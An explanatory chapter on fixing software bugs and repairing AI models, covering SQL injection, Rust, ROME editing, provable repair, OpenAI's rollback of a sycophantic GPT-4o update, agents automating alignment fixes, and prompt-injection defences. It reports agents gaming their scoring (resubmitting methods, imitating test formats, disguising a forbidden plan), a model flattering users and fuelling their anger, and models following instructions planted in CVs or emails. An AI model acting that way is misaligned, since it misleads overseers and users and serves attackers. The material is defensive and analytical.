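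A team can also undo a patch that does more harm than good. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) notes that reverting to the earlier code often fixes a regression if the cause is local, although it also brings back any bugs the patch had fixed.

A fixed bug therefore usually stays fixed, in large part because programmers make the fix in the program's text. The lines that nobody edited still contain the same instructions, and a reader of the corrected `average_positive` can see that it will be right for every list with at least one positive reading (as long as the sum doesn't overflow), not only for the list in the test.

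### Bugs that a design rules out

Programmers can sometimes prevent a whole class of bugs, so that they no longer have to find and patch each one. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose that a website looks up customers by surname, and that its code joins a fixed command to whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. A visitor called O'Brien will therefore get an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and reads the rest as part of the command. A malicious visitor can exploit the same flaw to make the database run their own commands, which is called SQL injection.

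A parameterised query removes the confusion:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this command and the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command without looking at the surname, then compares the visitor's text with the surnames in the table. It can't execute that text, whatever it contains, so the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs. This design became usual only after a decade of break-ins. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

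Design can also largely prevent memory errors, such as those in Heartbleed and FFmpeg. C lets a program read and write outside the memory allocated for its data. Memory-safe languages prevent this through rules that the compiler enforces and checks while the program runs. Java is memory-safe, so its faulty binary search stopped with an exception. Rust offers similar protection for low-level work that programmers used to do in C or C++.

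Google has been writing more and more of its Android operating system in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a few years later. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one such vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and had fixed it before release. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines.

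A rate based on a single vulnerability is very uncertain, and people have had much longer to find the bugs in the older code. But even if people found four more vulnerabilities in the Rust code, its rate would still be a thousand times lower than the older code's. Vander Stoep also reports that developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. That comparison is weaker evidence about the language, because the developers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

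Neither design removes every bug. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check, and the one vulnerability was in code of this kind. A programmer who translated the faulty `average_positive` into Rust would still get 3 instead of 4.5, because dividing by the wrong number is not a memory error.

### Ways to repair a model

No comparable design keeps a general-purpose chatbot from stating false dates or flattering its users, so developers repair models after they find the errors. They have several ways to do it:

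| Repair | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The data, objective or settings, and then all the weights | Costs too much for the largest models and may bring new errors |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on chosen examples | May spoil answers that were right |
| Rollback | All the weights, which return to an earlier version | Loses the improvements made since |
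| Editing | A few chosen weights | Often fails in realistic tests |
| Filtering | Nothing in the model; a separate program checks what goes in or comes out | Misses cases that the filter doesn't recognise |

Fine-tuning is the usual choice, but correcting one answer can change others because they share weights. In the one-weight model, fitting the mistyped example changed the answers to the other two because all three depended on the same number. It is much easier to change one answer without changing another in a large model, but each weight still contributes to many answers, and nobody can tell which ones by inspecting it.

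Developers can keep regression tests for a model too, such as questions that it used to get wrong. But passing one is much weaker evidence than it is for `average_positive`. A reader can see that the function's corrected code covers other lists, while the model may still get other wordings or related questions wrong.

### Changing one fact with ROME

Editing is meant to work more like a patch. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, it proceeds as follows:

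1. Find where the fact seems to be. The researchers added noise to the model's representation of the name, so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. The most effective were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.
2. Treat a table of weights *W* in one of those layers as a memory. It receives a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value *Wk*, which represents what the model has learned about it.
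3. Search for a new value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris".
4. Change *W* so that the key *k*\* for the Space Needle gives *v*\*, while other keys give nearly the same values as before.

The formula for the last step is

*W*_new = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) · (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The difference *v*\* − *Wk*\* is how far the old value is from the desired one. *C* is a table that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to direct the change away from those keys. The edit is "rank-one" because the numbers added to *W* are the product of a single column and a single row.

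A tiny memory shows what *C* does. It has two weights, 2 and 1, so for a key with two numbers it returns twice the first plus the second. An editor wants subject A to give 5 instead of 2. The simplest edit changes only the first weight, to 5. ROME's formula, with *C* calculated from the keys of subjects B and C, gives weights of 5 and 0.12:

| Subject | Key | Original value | After the simplest edit | After ROME's edit |
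|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.8 | 3.10 |

Both edits give A the right value. The simpler edit leaves B alone but changes C a lot, because C's key overlaps with A's. ROME changes both B and C, but keeps the sum of the squared changes as small as possible, at 1.98 instead of 3.24. It can't leave both unchanged, since two weights can't store three independent values. A real layer has thousands of numbers in each key, so one edit usually does much less harm to unrelated facts, but the harm can build up with more edits.

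In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited facts at many different layers and found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to how strongly the first step had pointed to that layer. The procedure therefore gives less support than it seems to for the idea that a fact has a location, even though the researchers looked for one, changed the weights there and got a new answer. In one of several variations of the editing task, the location did help to predict success, but knowing which layer had been edited was a far better predictor.

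An edit in one layer can override information that the model carries through many others, which may be why it matters so little which layer is edited. A method can therefore correctly identify where information passes through a model without showing where to edit the model. This is also a reason to be cautious about using attribution graphs to guide repairs.

### What edited models say when nobody helps them

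Papers on editing had reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the methods could correct real mistakes. They collected ordinary factual questions that models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. They edited the right answer into Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, one question at a time, and asked the question again in the usual way. The six methods succeeded on 38.5% of the questions on average, and ROME succeeded on 58.5%.

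The questions were only a little harder than those in earlier tests. Most of the difference came from how researchers had judged the answers. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model begins with "Pablo", so that a user would see a wrong name. The earlier tests would replace "Pablo" with "Horacio" before the model produced the next word, a practice called teacher forcing, and would give half a point if that word was "Coppola".

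The earlier tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. Without this cutoff, edited models often repeated themselves or went on to contradict the answer. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then kept repeating his name. In one comparison on the newer Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its answers reduced ROME's success from 95.4% to 47.8%.

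These tests made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model, whereas a company would have to keep correcting the same one. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Afterwards, ROME's edits produced the right answer for only 0.1% of the questions. The methods averaged 9.3%, or about 3% without the most successful one, a restricted form of fine-tuning. It reached 40.5% but badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. A method that stored its edits outside the original weights left unrelated answers intact, but its edits hardly ever worked.

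In a smaller experiment, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, then got worse with every later batch. This is direct evidence that repairs made with their method, a successor to ROME, don't last. A better method might still make lasting repairs, and all three models were small and old by 2026 standards.

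### Repairs with a guarantee

For small networks, researchers can prove that a repair works. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how. Engineers specify a set of inputs and the outputs they will accept, and the method finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that meets every requirement.

The one-weight model, which settled near 1.64 because of the typo, is a simple example. Suppose its output must be within 10% of the input for every input from 1 to 3. The output is *w* times the input, so the weight has to be between 0.9 and 1.1, and the smallest change that achieves this sets it to 1.1. Engineers don't need to test inputs such as 1.5 or 2.7, because the inequality holds for every number in the range. If they also required an output of at least 5.4 for the input 3, the weight would have to be at least 1.8, and the method would prove that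 no weight meets both requirements.

Real networks are harder to repair because many use neurons that output 0 whenever their sum is negative, so changing a weight in one layer can turn neurons in later layers on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repaired copy calculates the values. Changing the repaired copy's weights therefore doesn't turn any neurons on or off, so each requirement becomes an inequality in the weights of the chosen layer. A standard technique called linear programming then finds the smallest change that satisfies every requirement.

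The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as all the pictures on a line between a clear image and a foggy one. It divides the line into stretches on which no neuron switches on or off. If the output meets the requirements at both ends of a stretch, it also meets them everywhere in between. The method also works for flat regions with more dimensions, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. It has been applied to image classifiers and to a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions.

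This is a stronger guarantee than any regression test gives, for programs or for models. But it covers only the inputs the engineers specified, and the model's answers to other inputs may get worse. The requirements must also be numerical inequalities. An engineer can require that the score for "dog" be higher than the score for "wolf" on certain pictures, but nobody knows how to write an inequality that requires a model not to flatter a user.

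### A model that agreed too much

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count.

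The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, what the system remembered about each user, and newer data. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One of the new signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

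Nothing in this account suggests a bug in the code, so the flattery counts as a learned error. It violated OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the evaluations that the company used before launch measured sycophancy. The general evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

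The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Rollback suited this case for much the same reasons that programmers undo a patch. The company didn't yet know which change was responsible, and the trouble may have come from a combination of changes, so it couldn't just remove one. Training a new version would have taken longer, and the existing tests would not have shown whether it was any better. The old weights had already been in use, so their behaviour was familiar, and restoring the file restored that behaviour exactly.

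But rollback works only if an earlier version doesn't have the error. If every version of a model has learned the same false date, rolling back won't correct it. The flattery could also return in a later update, so OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which would serve as regression tests.

### Automated repair of ten failures

Once developers can measure a failure, they can try many repairs and keep the best one. AI agents can now do much of this work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures:

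- sycophancy
- complying with harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions planted in documents or other data
- seeking power
- deception
- claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a loophole in a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- answering confidently without knowing

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with between two and seven billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, another copy of Claude, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

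The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Three to five tests measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.4. A repair that leaves one test unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't score well by fitting a single test. When the researchers used a single test, the repairs didn't carry over to others.

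The researchers checked for side effects and for repairs that work only on the tests used to develop them. For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons made with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke misconduct.

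Each repaired model also had to keep its general knowledge and its ability to do arithmetic and follow instructions. The researchers rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the new model's score on any of these was entirely below the original model's interval. This rule is lenient, since a model that originally scored 80% on a test of 1,000 questions could lose almost five percentage points and still pass. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, refers to "preserving" general capability, while the retitled version says "largely preserving".

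The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose repairs for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison is uneven, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

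Fixing one failure can worsen another, much as a Firefox patch for scrolling disturbed the search box. In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 therefore worked on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any repair that made one failure significantly worse. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to raise that particular score, while Anthropic's full training has to prevent many failures besides these ten.

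The researchers found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In most, an agent tried to resubmit the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in others an agent imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these cases became a reported result. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. They argue that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard for people to check, so automated work could look convincing and still contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice.

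Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only on failures that somebody can already measure. OpenAI, for example, could have used it against sycophancy in April 2025 only after deciding to test for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also didn't examine whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which they would need to do before claiming that the repairs last.

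### Instructions and data in one stream

Filters do not change a model's weights. A hospital whose model misreads photographs from one type of camera can use an ordinary program to reject those photographs. This filter is reliable as long as each file records the camera. Filtering text by meaning is much harder because people can express the same thing in many ways.

This difficulty is central to prompt injection, a security problem named in 2022. Suppose a company asks a language model whether an applicant's CV meets its requirements. The program puts the company's instructions and the CV into one prompt. If the CV contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. This looks like SQL injection, where a database treats a visitor's text as a command, and many security specialists expect a similar fix.

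David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database has separate procedures for carrying out commands and for comparing text, so a parameterised query can keep a surname from being run as a command. A language model handles instructions and data with the same procedure, which predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train it to give priority to certain instructions, mark the parts of the prompt that are data, or try to detect suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks the problem may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

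Lowering a model's failure rate helps less against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model wrongly follows 1% of planted instructions, and attempts succeed independently of each other, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The repairs for this failure by Chen and colleagues have the same limitation, as does training a classifier to resist adversarial examples, as long as an attacker can keep looking for inputs that still fool it.

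According to David C, it is better to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person and to limit what can happen when it does. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with few rights can trick it into using its own greater rights on their behalf. One simple rule, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model is processing someone's text, the system should give it no more power than that person has.

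For example, an assistant could collect meetings from a user's emails in three steps:

1. A model reads the emails. It has no access to any tools and can only return a date, a time and a title.
2. An ordinary program checks that the date and time have the right form and adds the meeting to the user's own calendar.
3. If the user wants to send anything, a separate program asks for approval and shows the recipient.

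A misleading email could still put a false meeting in the calendar. It couldn't make the assistant forward the user's other emails, because the model that reads the email has no way to send anything, whatever it outputs. Protection against that harm can be as firm as a parameterised query's, because ordinary code enforces the boundary in both cases. So even if nobody can fully cure prompt injection, as the NCSC claims, there can still be strong guarantees about what a successful injection can do. David C cites a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on such designs.

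Restricting how an assistant acts on instructions in documents makes it less useful. A parameterised query takes nothing away from the website's users, because a surname is never supposed to be a command. But people often want an assistant to do what a document asks, such as booking the room that a colleague requests in an email. If the system allows this, another sender may be able to use the same permission. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
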